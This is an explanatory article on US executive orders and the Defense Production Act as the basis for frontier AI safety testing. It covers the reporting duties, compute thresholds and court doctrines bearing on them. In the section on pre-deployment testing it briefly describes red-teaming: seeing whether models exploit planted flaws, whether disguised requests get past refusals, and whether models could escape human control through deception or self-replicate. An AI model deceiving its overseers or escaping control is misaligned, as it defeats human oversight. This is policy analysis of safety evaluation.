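# Executive orders on AI safety testing and whether they survive a change of government

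## What executive directives are and how AI testing came under them

An executive directive is a written instruction from a head of government to the officials under them. In the United States, the best-known kind is the executive order, a numbered and usually public document in which the president tells federal agencies what to do. Since 2023, American presidents have used such directives, along with agency guidance and agreements with companies, to arrange safety tests for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Congress has passed no law requiring these tests, so the arrangements rest on what a president can do without new legislation, and a later president can undo much of it in the same way.

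### The instruments and whom they bind

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. The practice goes back to George Washington, who asked the heads of the departments for an account of their affairs, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. An order has legal force only when the president draws on an existing power, either from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the presidency, or from a statute in which Congress has handed over some of its own power. Lawyers call this second kind delegated authority. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

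An executive order binds federal agencies and their staff, though not always all of them. Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), the order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, left independent regulatory agencies out of its definition of "agency" (White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Congress placed these agencies, which include the Federal Trade Commission, at some distance from the White House. Executive orders also don't usually give outsiders rights they can enforce. Under the standard closing clause of EO 14409, President Donald Trump's June 2026 order on AI testing, no one gains a right to sue the government over the order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The president can still hold an agency's head to account if the agency neglects a test the president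 ordered.

Presidents issue directives under many other names. *Executive orders and their cousins*, published by Good Authority, puts the number of types above twenty. The presidential memorandum is among the most common, and it can bind agencies just as an order does. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a directive's title makes no difference to its legal effect. But an executive order with general legal effect must appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, while a memorandum appears there only if the president decides that it has such effect. Proclamations traditionally address the public, on subjects from Thanksgiving to trade, but they too need a grant of power to be binding. Without one they are "at best hortatory", according to a 1957 House committee report that Richards quotes.

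Presidents use national security memoranda to instruct the military, intelligence and other security agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) reports that many such documents stay classified for years after the administration that wrote them has left. George W. Bush called them National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama called them Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump calls them National Security Presidential Memoranda. Trump signed one on AI, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, three days after EO 14409. In it, he told the security agencies to work with industry to give their staff the most advanced frontier models, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. When such a directive is secret, nobody outside government can check whether the agencies have carried it out.

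Federal agencies can also issue guidance, which is published advice that companies don't have to follow. In EO 14110, Biden gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards laboratory, 270 days to produce such guidance on developing and testing AI safely. On 26 July 2024, the last day of that period, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) that NIST had published final frameworks on managing the risks of generative AI and developing it securely. The announcement also covered guidelines on how developers can prevent harm from misuse of their models. These came from the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

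An agency rule, by contrast, binds companies. An agency can issue one only under a statute, and it must normally publish a draft and take public comments first. The Administrative Procedure Act sets these procedures for agencies, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the act does not cover the president. A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto. It can bind companies and agencies, and within constitutional limits it also binds the president.

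### From president to company

None of these instruments gives a president direct authority over a private AI laboratory. Executive orders usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", as the House committee put it in 1957. In September 2026, for example, Trump directed government agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The directive did not bind OpenAI or Google, which could still call their products whatever they liked. A president needs a statute, a contract or the firm's consent to reach a firm directly.

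The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industry and national defence, shows how a president can issue orders using powers granted by Congress. The act authorised the president to make firms put defence contracts ahead of other business and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Trump issued an order finding that meat and poultry met the act's criteria. He delegated his powers over food supplies to the secretary of agriculture and told him to keep the processing plants running. In 2023 Biden used the same act to make AI developers report the results of safety tests.

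The libertarian Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Executive Orders and Presidential Directives* lists EO 14110 among the orders that create economic uncertainty, on the ground that it would extend government control over the AI sector. This criticism best fits the reporting duty. It applies less to the NIST guidelines, which came out of the same order, because companies could ignore them.

A president can use federal contracts to influence companies because the government is a large customer. Obama set a minimum wage for federal contractors by executive order in 2014. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to stop the government from using AI models "that include ideological biases or social agendas", as the White House described it in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order applies to the agencies that choose the software.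 Developers with no federal customers can disregard it, but those that want to sell to the government have a reason to comply, which is stronger the more they value those sales.

EO 14409 relies on developers' consent. Trump ordered officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models before other outside partners received them. He also specified that nothing in that section of the order authorised compulsory licensing. In early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met the government at the White House, and the meeting produced a voluntary framework, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The weakness of this approach is that if a major developer declines, the government does not see its model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling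 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew lawmakers' attention to this gap.

A president can also seek promises from companies without issuing an order. Trump did so in September 2026 with an accord he called "morally binding", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

### Pre-deployment testing and red-teaming

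Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Much of it is red-teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make the system fail or do harm. To find out whether a model could help criminals break into computers, testers might put it on an isolated network, plant a security flaw in one of the machines, and record whether the model finds and exploits the flaw and how much human help it needs. They would then make the same requests with the developer's safeguards switched on to see whether persistence or disguise gets past the model's refusals. Testing without safeguards is also necessary because safeguards can fail or a thief can remove them. In EO 14110, Biden therefore counted a model as potentially dangerous for what it could do, even if its developer had added protections against misuse.

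The government needs access to an unreleased model to run any such test. NIST obtained this access through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, under which it was to receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service noted two shortcomings: the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier model developer.

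Officials are now supposed to look for a narrower range of risks. Biden's order covered cyberattacks, help for non-experts in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model's ability to escape human control through deception. The process in EO 14409 covers only cyber abilities. It relies on classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold to become a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service saw this change as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of making systems act in line with human values, towards security against outside threats.

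### Why presidents used directives

One attraction of executive orders was speed. An order lets a president act first and alone, leaving Congress to respond, as the political scientist Sharece Thrower argues in *Trump’s executive orders can make change*. In EO 14409, Trump set deadlines of 30 and 60 days for most of the tasks. Drafting an order still takes time, however. Under a procedure that President John F. Kennedy set in 1962, the White House budget office reviews the draft, Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and other agencies comment. The text commonly goes through at least three versions. A president in a hurry can skip this procedure without legal consequence because it is itself only an executive order.

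The absence of AI legislation also limited what presidents could put in their orders on AI testing, more than it explains why they issued them. Thrower finds that modern presidents issue fewer orders when the other party holds Congress, because a hostile Congress can hold hearings, cut off money or stall nominees. This contradicts the common account that presidents turn to orders when Congress blocks them. Among the proposals in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would make pre-deployment evaluation compulsory for certain models, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would deal with security testing of frontier models. Neither was law when the Congressional Research Service surveyed the field in July 2026. With no statute written for the purpose, Biden used one from 1950 to compel reports, and Trump asked for cooperation.

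The agencies already had staff who could do parts of the work. NIST had published a general framework for managing AI risks before Biden signed his order. Biden told it to work with the Department of Energy on places where developers could test their models, and Trump gave the cyber threshold to the NSA. That threshold would be hard to write into a public statute because it rests on secret knowledge of how attacks work and may need to change with each generation of models. An order can put such specialists to work at once, but it cannot appropriate money for them, and EO 14409 is expressly subject to the funds that Congress makes available. The order called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities under the Treasury, which had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

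Directives with continuing effect stay in force when a president leaves office, until a successor amends or revokes them. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and lasted less than fifteen months. Trump's three-page order on testing came almost a year and a half after Biden's ended. The White House accord followed in September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

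| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven AI companies promise the Biden White House that they will test their systems before release, among other commitments. |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs EO 14110, with instructions to agencies on AI testing and a duty on some developers to report their results. |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes EO 14110 on the first day of his second term, through EO 14148. |
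| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs EO 14409, which provides for voluntary government access to models with advanced cyber abilities before their wider release. |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. |

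## How the 2023 order obliged companies to report safety tests

To make AI developers report their safety tests, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), in which Congress had already given the president power to demand information from industry. Obama delegated that power to the Commerce Department in 2012 through EO 13603, and the department passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveys the defence industry. Section 4.2 of Biden's EO 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to use the power on AI companies.

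### The power Biden used

BIS quoted the provision when it proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as far as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the act. It expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The words "or otherwise" let BIS send companies a questionnaire without first making a rule and waiting for public comments.

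Biden used this power only to require information, reports and records, though the act also allows officials to inspect premises and take sworn testimony. He did not use the act's stronger powers over contracts and materials.

Because the DPA concerns national defence, BIS had to explain how a commercial AI model's test results were relevant to it. The Act's definition of national defence helped, since it includes homeland security and space as well as military production. BIS pointed out that makers of aircraft, tanks, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already built AI into their products. It said the government needed to know how developers had tested their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause fatal accidents, and how they protected them, because attackers might disable or manipulate a model. BIS also argued that foreign adversaries or terrorists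 might use a model to develop weapons, and that the defence industry had to prepare for this.

The link to defence is closest for models that the armed forces might use. Critics questioned whether the Defense Production Act covered tests of a consumer chatbot's ability to help with biological weapons, where the link is looser.

### Who had to report, and what

The duty fell on companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop one, so a company could owe a report before its model existed. Biden defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does.

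First, developers had to report any current or planned work on training such a model, and the physical and digital protections meant to stop sophisticated attackers from tampering with the training.

Companies also had to report who owned and held a model's weights, and how they protected those weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission.

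The third subject was safety testing. Developers had to give the results of red-team tests based on guidance from NIST, and describe what they had done to improve those results. Until NIST produced its guidance, they had to include the results of any tests they had run in four areas:

- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
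- whether someone could use it to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

Companies and individuals with large computing clusters had a separate duty to report where each cluster was and how much computing power it had, even if they did not develop models.

### Reporting tests, running them and passing them

A government can require a developer to run safety tests, report the results, or meet a standard before releasing a model. Section 4.2 required only reporting and set no safety standard. The White House adviser Ben Buchanan described something stricter in a January 2024 interview carried by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2024). He said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release, and that companies "need to meet that bar". Under section 4.2, however, a developer whose model gave alarming help with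 a biological weapon would have complied by reporting the result accurately, and could then have released the model without breaching the section.

It is less clear whether developers had to run tests at all. The interim wording covered tests that a company "has conducted", so a company that had conducted none had no results to report. The wording for the period after NIST issued its guidance is more ambiguous, because it refers to the results of "relevant" tests based on that guidance, which seems to imply that such tests would exist. Still, the section doesn't instruct companies to run them, and NIST's guidance was voluntary. BIS didn't resolve this in its 2024 proposal, where it asked for red-team results without tying them to NIST's guidance.

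A duty to report can still change what companies do. A leading developer might rather test whether its model could help someone make a bioweapon than tell the government it had never checked. That pressure depends on officials reading the reports closely and on the company caring what they think, and Biden could not guarantee either by order.

Section 4.2 didn't require companies to hand over their models either. Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Department of Energy to plan its own evaluation tools within 270 days and to build them as far as the law and its budget allowed. The tools had to assess, at a minimum, whether a model could produce nuclear, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats, and to cover abilities that models were likely to gain soon. The government still needed a developer's consent to use the tools on an unreleased commercial model,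 such as the consent Anthropic and OpenAI gave in their agreements with NIST.

### The computing thresholds

Biden told the secretary of commerce to define the technical conditions for the reporting duty. He based his own interim conditions on computing power because developers can estimate it before training a model, while officials can't know how dangerous a model is until it exists. The main threshold was 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as an addition or a multiplication) over a model's entire training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

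A common rule of thumb gives a model's position relative to these lines:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A language model learns from tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. As each token passes through the model, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for every parameter. It then performs about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, for a total of about six.

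Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is 38 per cent of the main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the developer would not have had to report anything about the model under the interim conditions. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. A biological model with 20 billion parameters would reach its lower threshold with about 830 billion.

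Computers often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single combined step, and a developer that counted each combined step as one operation would halve its total. BIS specified in its 2024 proposal that the combined step counts as two operations, which matches the rule of thumb.

The interim threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The machines also had to be in a single data centre and connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster exactly at this threshold would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same job would take 29 days. The 405-billion-parameter model would need only 4.4 days at full speed, so the owner of a reportable cluster could train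 a series of models that size without having to report any of them.

BIS proposed to change some of these conditions in September 2024:

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | No change |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training | Same threshold, but in a separate survey |
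| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, with links above 300 gigabits per second and no single-site condition |

Without the single-site condition, a developer could not have escaped the duty by spreading a well-connected cluster over several buildings. The faster link speed would have narrowed the duty by excluding clusters with slower networks. BIS also specified that owners should measure computing speed "without sparsity", which means ignoring a shortcut that lets chips skip some calculations and raises their advertised speeds.

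The interim conditions used computing power as a stand-in for danger, which is imperfect because they covered harmless models above the threshold and exempted models just below it, however well those did at dangerous tasks. The threshold was high for its time. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said the minimum level for reporting was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty therefore applied mostly to the next generation of models, which made the reports on training plans more important.

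### The first demands and the proposed rule

BIS issued its first survey on 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline. The same day, the law firm Akin Gump's bulletin *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at Stanford University that the administration was preparing to use the DPA in this way. On 29 January, a White House fact sheet announced that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" vital information, especially their safety test results.

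The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing potential dual-use foundation models or planning to do so. BIS's proposed rule later called it a "mandatory survey", while its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called it a "pilot survey". It could be both, since companies had to answer but BIS was still working out how to collect the information regularly. Biden had ordered reporting "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide.

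The proposed rule, which BIS published on 11 September 2024, would have filled this gap. Every quarter, developers and cluster owners would have emailed BIS a list of the training runs and clusters above the thresholds they planned for the next six months. A company planning a large training run for September, for example, would have had to report it by 15 April. BIS would then have sent detailed questions about the company's training, its protection of model weights and its red-team results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. Once it had no more large projects, it would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

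BIS also added a fourth category of required information, covering anything else about a model's safety and reliability, or about risks to national security. It attributed all four categories to section 4.2, though Biden's order contains only the first three. The addition would have let officials ask about dangers that nobody had foreseen in 2023, but it would also have made it harder for companies to predict what they would have to disclose.

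The paperwork would have been modest for companies of this size. BIS estimated that it would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Secrecy was the more sensitive issue, and BIS invited public comments until 11 October 2024 on how it should collect and store the information. A proposed rule is not binding until the agency issues a final version, and Trump revoked the order behind this one in January 2025.

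### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The quarterly rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A developer based abroad could have avoided it while renting American computers over the internet. Biden dealt with such customers in a separate part of section 4.2, using a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate certain dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency.

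Biden relied on an emergency that Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and told Congress in a White House message that the threat continued. He directed the secretary of commerce to propose rules requiring American companies that rent out computing power to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model with abilities that could be useful for cyberattacks. Until the secretary chose a better test, a model counted if its training required more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ threshold.

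Many foreign customers rent through a middleman, so Biden extended the plan to foreign resellers. An American provider would have to stop a reseller from offering its services unless the reseller also reported such training runs. Another set of rules, to be proposed within 180 days, would make resellers check who their customers were and record their names, addresses, sources of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

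Commerce published its proposal on foreign cloud customers on 29 January 2024, according to the law firm Mintz's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones (AI EO January Update)* (2024). The proposal served a different purpose from the safety reports. Cloud companies would have to report, at a minimum, that a foreign customer was training a powerful model and who the customer was. They would not have to report how the model performed in safety tests, which they would often have no way of knowing, so officials could not have learned from these reports whether the model was dangerous.

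### What companies filed

About a year after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce announced that developers had notified it of their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. This confirms that the reporting duty had some effect, but it doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether officials acted on the information.

The reports were secret by design, as the DPA bars the government from publishing confidential business information it collects this way unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Companies had good reason to want this protection, because a report on how they guard their model weights could help a thief. But it also kept outside researchers from comparing developers' results or checking the government's claim that the system was working.

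### Whether the power still exists

The DPA has had an expiry date since 1950, so Congress must keep renewing it. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals, and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. One lasted from October 1990 to August 1991. The more recent one began on 30 September 2025, when most of the act's powers expired, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

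Four sections of the act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but the power to demand information is not one of them. That power lapsed in autumn 2025 and returned on 12 November, when Trump signed a spending law that extended the act to 30 January 2026. A defence law in December extended it again, to 30 September 2026. If Biden's order had still been in force in autumn 2025, BIS would have gone about six weeks without the power that the reporting duty depended on.

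Congress has since briefly extended the DPA again, until 11 December 2026, through a stopgap spending act (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed the act by 370 votes to 48 on 1 September, and Trump signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In August 2026 Congress also had before it the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law by five years and amend it, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. In early December 2026, a president could still use the power Biden used, but it will lapse within days unless Congress renews it again.

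## Legal limits on testing requirements made without a statute

Even while the DPA is in force, a president can demand only what Congress authorised in it, and a company can challenge a demand in court. Most challenges to executive orders fail. The challenger has to prove that the president exceeded his authority, and the Cato Institute counts only 14 orders that courts had struck down, in whole or in part, by 1999. AI testing requirements are more vulnerable to legal challenge than most orders because officials have to base them on statutes written for other purposes.

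### Three levels of presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him two months later in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. Judges still use the test Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case.

Jackson sorted presidential acts into three groups by what Congress had done. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends on circumstances. His power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, because he has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress can validly limit. Jackson put the steel seizure in this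 last group. The DPA, then less than two years old, offered Truman a procedure for taking over property, but his lawyers admitted that he had not used it and complained that it was too slow.

Much of Biden's EO 14110 was safe under this test, since a president may tell agencies how to test and buy the AI they use themselves. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a House subcommittee, conceded this and accepted that Biden could also have agencies gather information and apply their existing powers. His legal objection was to section 4.2, which imposed a reporting duty on private companies. Biden's authority to impose that duty was at its strongest if the DPA covers it. Otherwise he had little authority, because the Constitution gives a president few powers of his own over domestic business.

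Chilson added that Congress was then considering 78 AI bills, and that a president can't take over a decision that Congress is still making. But pending bills are weak evidence of what Congress wants. Before the steel seizure, Congress had debated letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Chilson pointed to no similar vote against AI reporting. Courts have sometimes even treated Congress's silence about an executive order as consent, as the Cato Institute complains.

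### How courts read broad statutes

For forty years, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. BIS published its proposed AI reporting rule less than three months later, so it could not have counted on a court to defer to its view of the DPA. But the Court also recognised that Congress can leave a choice to officials, often by using a word such as "appropriate". Section 705 of the DPA, the information-gathering provision BIS relied on, contains that word, followed by "in his discretion".

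Under a second doctrine, the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that officials may make a decision of great economic or political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its authority to determine the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court refused to read those words as permission to force a nationwide move away from coal.

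In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a president's own use of a statute, IEEPA. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the statute to put tariffs on imports from all trading partners. The statute lets a president "regulate" importation but doesn't mention tariffs or duties. On 20 February 2026, six justices held that it gives no power to impose them.

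The six disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others applied the major questions doctrine and rejected any exception for emergency statutes. Justice Elena Kagan and two others reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text. The three dissenters wanted to exempt foreign affairs from the doctrine, but all three had joined the majority that applied it in a domestic case, West Virginia v. EPA. Six justices might therefore require clear statutory language for a testing duty on American laboratories, and the other three might reject the duty without the doctrine if the text is a poor fit.

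The tariff ruling is also relevant to Biden's plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers, which depended on IEEPA. The ruling did not settle how far the power to "regulate" imports otherwise extends. IEEPA also lets a president "investigate" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A report about a foreign customer renting American computers fits those words fairly well, but a safety test that an American developer runs on its own model does not. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) listed IEEPA among the most promising statutes for overseeing AI. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) dismissed it as a basis for compulsory vetting of American companies' models because courts would be unlikely to accept such a stretched reading.

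### Compelled speech and trade secrets

Even a clear statute would have to respect the Constitution. The First Amendment protects people and companies from some orders to speak, though courts more readily uphold orders to disclose plain facts about a product. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to state certain costs in their advertisements, because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial". But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment. The law made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, and the court reasoned that these reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested subjects.

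Most red-team results resemble the first kind of disclosure because they report facts, such as whether a model found and exploited a software flaw, though testers may disagree about how to measure this. A duty to explain what a developer considers an acceptable risk, or how its model handles political persuasion, would be easier to challenge.

Confidentiality helps the government's case, because a company that reports privately to officials doesn't have to deliver a message to the public, but it is not a complete defence. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the state the names of their major donors, although the state had promised to keep them confidential. That case concerned freedom of association, so it applies only weakly to technical data about a model. The same foundation later opposed the BIS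 rule mainly on other grounds, arguing that it misused the DPA, could stifle innovation and would threaten companies' proprietary information (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2024).

The leading case on trade secrets submitted to the government is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), in which Monsanto objected to the government's use and disclosure of its pesticide data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality and then breaks the promise. A company can therefore use trade secrecy more easily to resist publication of its information than to avoid reporting it to the government.

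Under section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, an official who wilfully discloses protected information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both. But the president may still release the information for national defence. Because companies know this when they report, a later claim for compensation would be harder to win.

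### Money

The Constitution forbids the Treasury from paying money that Congress has not appropriated. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990). A retired Navy welder had lost part of his disability pension after following wrong advice from a government employee, and the Court held that such a mistake could not justify a payment that no statute allowed.

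A president can't pay for more AI testing by executive order, because Congress controls federal spending. Congress can cut off a programme's money on purpose, but it can also limit a programme by accident. GovCon Wire reported that the stopgap act of September 2026 holds most programmes at their 2026 funding levels until 11 December, and the Congressional Record lists the Commerce Department's appropriations among those the act continues. If Trump had ordered CAISI to test twice as many models that autumn, Commerce would have had to find most of the money within its existing budget.

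### Whether the reporting duty exceeded the Defense Production Act

Republicans in Congress attacked section 4.2 within weeks of its publication. At a hearing in March 2024, recorded by the U.S. House of Representatives, the subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, called this use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal" and cited the attorneys general of 20 states. The argument has three premises:

1. The DPA concerns production for national defence.
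2. The reporting duty applied to commercial software in peacetime.
3. A power this important needs clear words from Congress.

From these the critics conclude that Biden lacked the authority he claimed.

Chilson described the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a way for the government to obtain what it needs to defend the country. Officials can use Title I to have government contracts filled first and Title III to pay for new production capacity. They have mostly used section 705, in Title VII, to find out where that money should go. He argued that Biden's order would produce only "reams of filings" and might even discourage production by burdening the largest models.

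Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief from the free-market Mercatus Center, makes the more careful version of this argument. She accepts that section 705 is worded broadly. But the information collected under it must help the president administer the DPA, and she reads the act as a means of keeping critical goods available. AI was not in short supply, so she sees no shortage that the reports could have helped prevent. She also wants courts to require a concrete "nexus", or link, between an order and the purposes of the statute it relies on.

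Mehra takes this test from Chamber of Commerce v. Reich (1996), in which a federal appeals court struck down President Bill Clinton's ban on government contracts with firms that permanently replaced strikers. The judges' main reason was that the ban conflicted with federal labour law. Biden's case involved no such conflict, so the precedent helps her less than it first appears to.

The fullest defence is Bullock's *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI. He points out that Congress has repeatedly widened the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence, which now includes protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its 2000–2001 energy crisis. Bullock also cites presidents'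 use of the act to block Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies, but this example is weaker because Congress wrote a specific provision on foreign takeovers. A better example is the survey of the AI industry that BIS conducted under the act in 1994.

The text of section 705 also supports the defenders on this point. Congress added the passage on studies of American industry in 2003, and such a study can reasonably cover whether a product works safely as well as how much of it exists.

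**Commercial software in peacetime.** Chilson called the DPA an emergency power and argued that there was no emergency, because AI had been developing for decades, the United States was ahead, and Biden's "ongoing" duty had no end date. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked why Biden had invoked the act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production.

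The act also applies outside emergencies, however. Mehra herself quotes its aim of meeting defence needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Even the much stronger powers in Title I require no declared emergency today. The Congressional Research Service explains that the DPA Modernization Act would add that condition, along with alternatives for natural disasters and public health emergencies.

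The critics' objection to the duty's lack of an end date is stronger. Bullock replies that nothing in the act forbids a continuous survey, but he acknowledges that officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies. The section also requires regulations to ensure that officials define an inquiry's scope and purpose before starting it, and that no other agency already has adequate data. BIS could meet those conditions more easily for its single survey of January 2024 than for quarterly questions without a fixed list of subjects.

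Mehra suggests that the reporting duty might fall under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. Companies would need staff and systems to prepare the reports, and compliance could delay their products. She also notes that legislators in 45 states introduced 694 AI bills in 2024, a sign of the subject's political importance. When she wrote, courts had mostly applied the doctrine to agencies, and she called it only "not inconceivable" that they would extend it to executive orders. Roberts's opinion in the tariff case has since made that extension more plausible.

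This premise is weakest for reporting alone. Congress expressly allowed the president to obtain information and require reports, but it never mentioned tariffs in IEEPA. The costs were also small. At $200 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to $1 million for the whole industry. Roberts's examples of major questions included student loan cancellations worth $430 billion and an eviction ban worth nearly $50 billion. Mehra had no dollar figures for the wider costs she feared.

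The premise is much stronger if a president goes beyond reporting. In May 2026, when the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models, Ball and Frazier examined whether it could make the review compulsory. They found no clear basis in the DPA for forcing a company to hand over a model. They read the DPA's power to inspect a company's "premises or property" as a way to find weak points in the supply chains needed for war, though a defender of compulsory review could argue that it might cover a model on the company's servers. A rule that kept a model off the market until it passed a test would have even less support in the DPA's text.

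Even Mehra thinks a president could use the DPA to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities, if the order addressed specific foreign threats and tied each demand to a defence need. Her disagreement with Bullock is therefore partly about how Biden justified and drafted the order. Bullock's reading of the DPA's text is stronger for a limited survey of security and test results.

When Bullock wrote in October 2024, no company had forced a resolution of the dispute. Trump revoked the order three months later, before BIS had finished its rule. In their 2026 analysis, Ball and Frazier cite no court judgment on the duty and rely on the act's wording and on Mehra.

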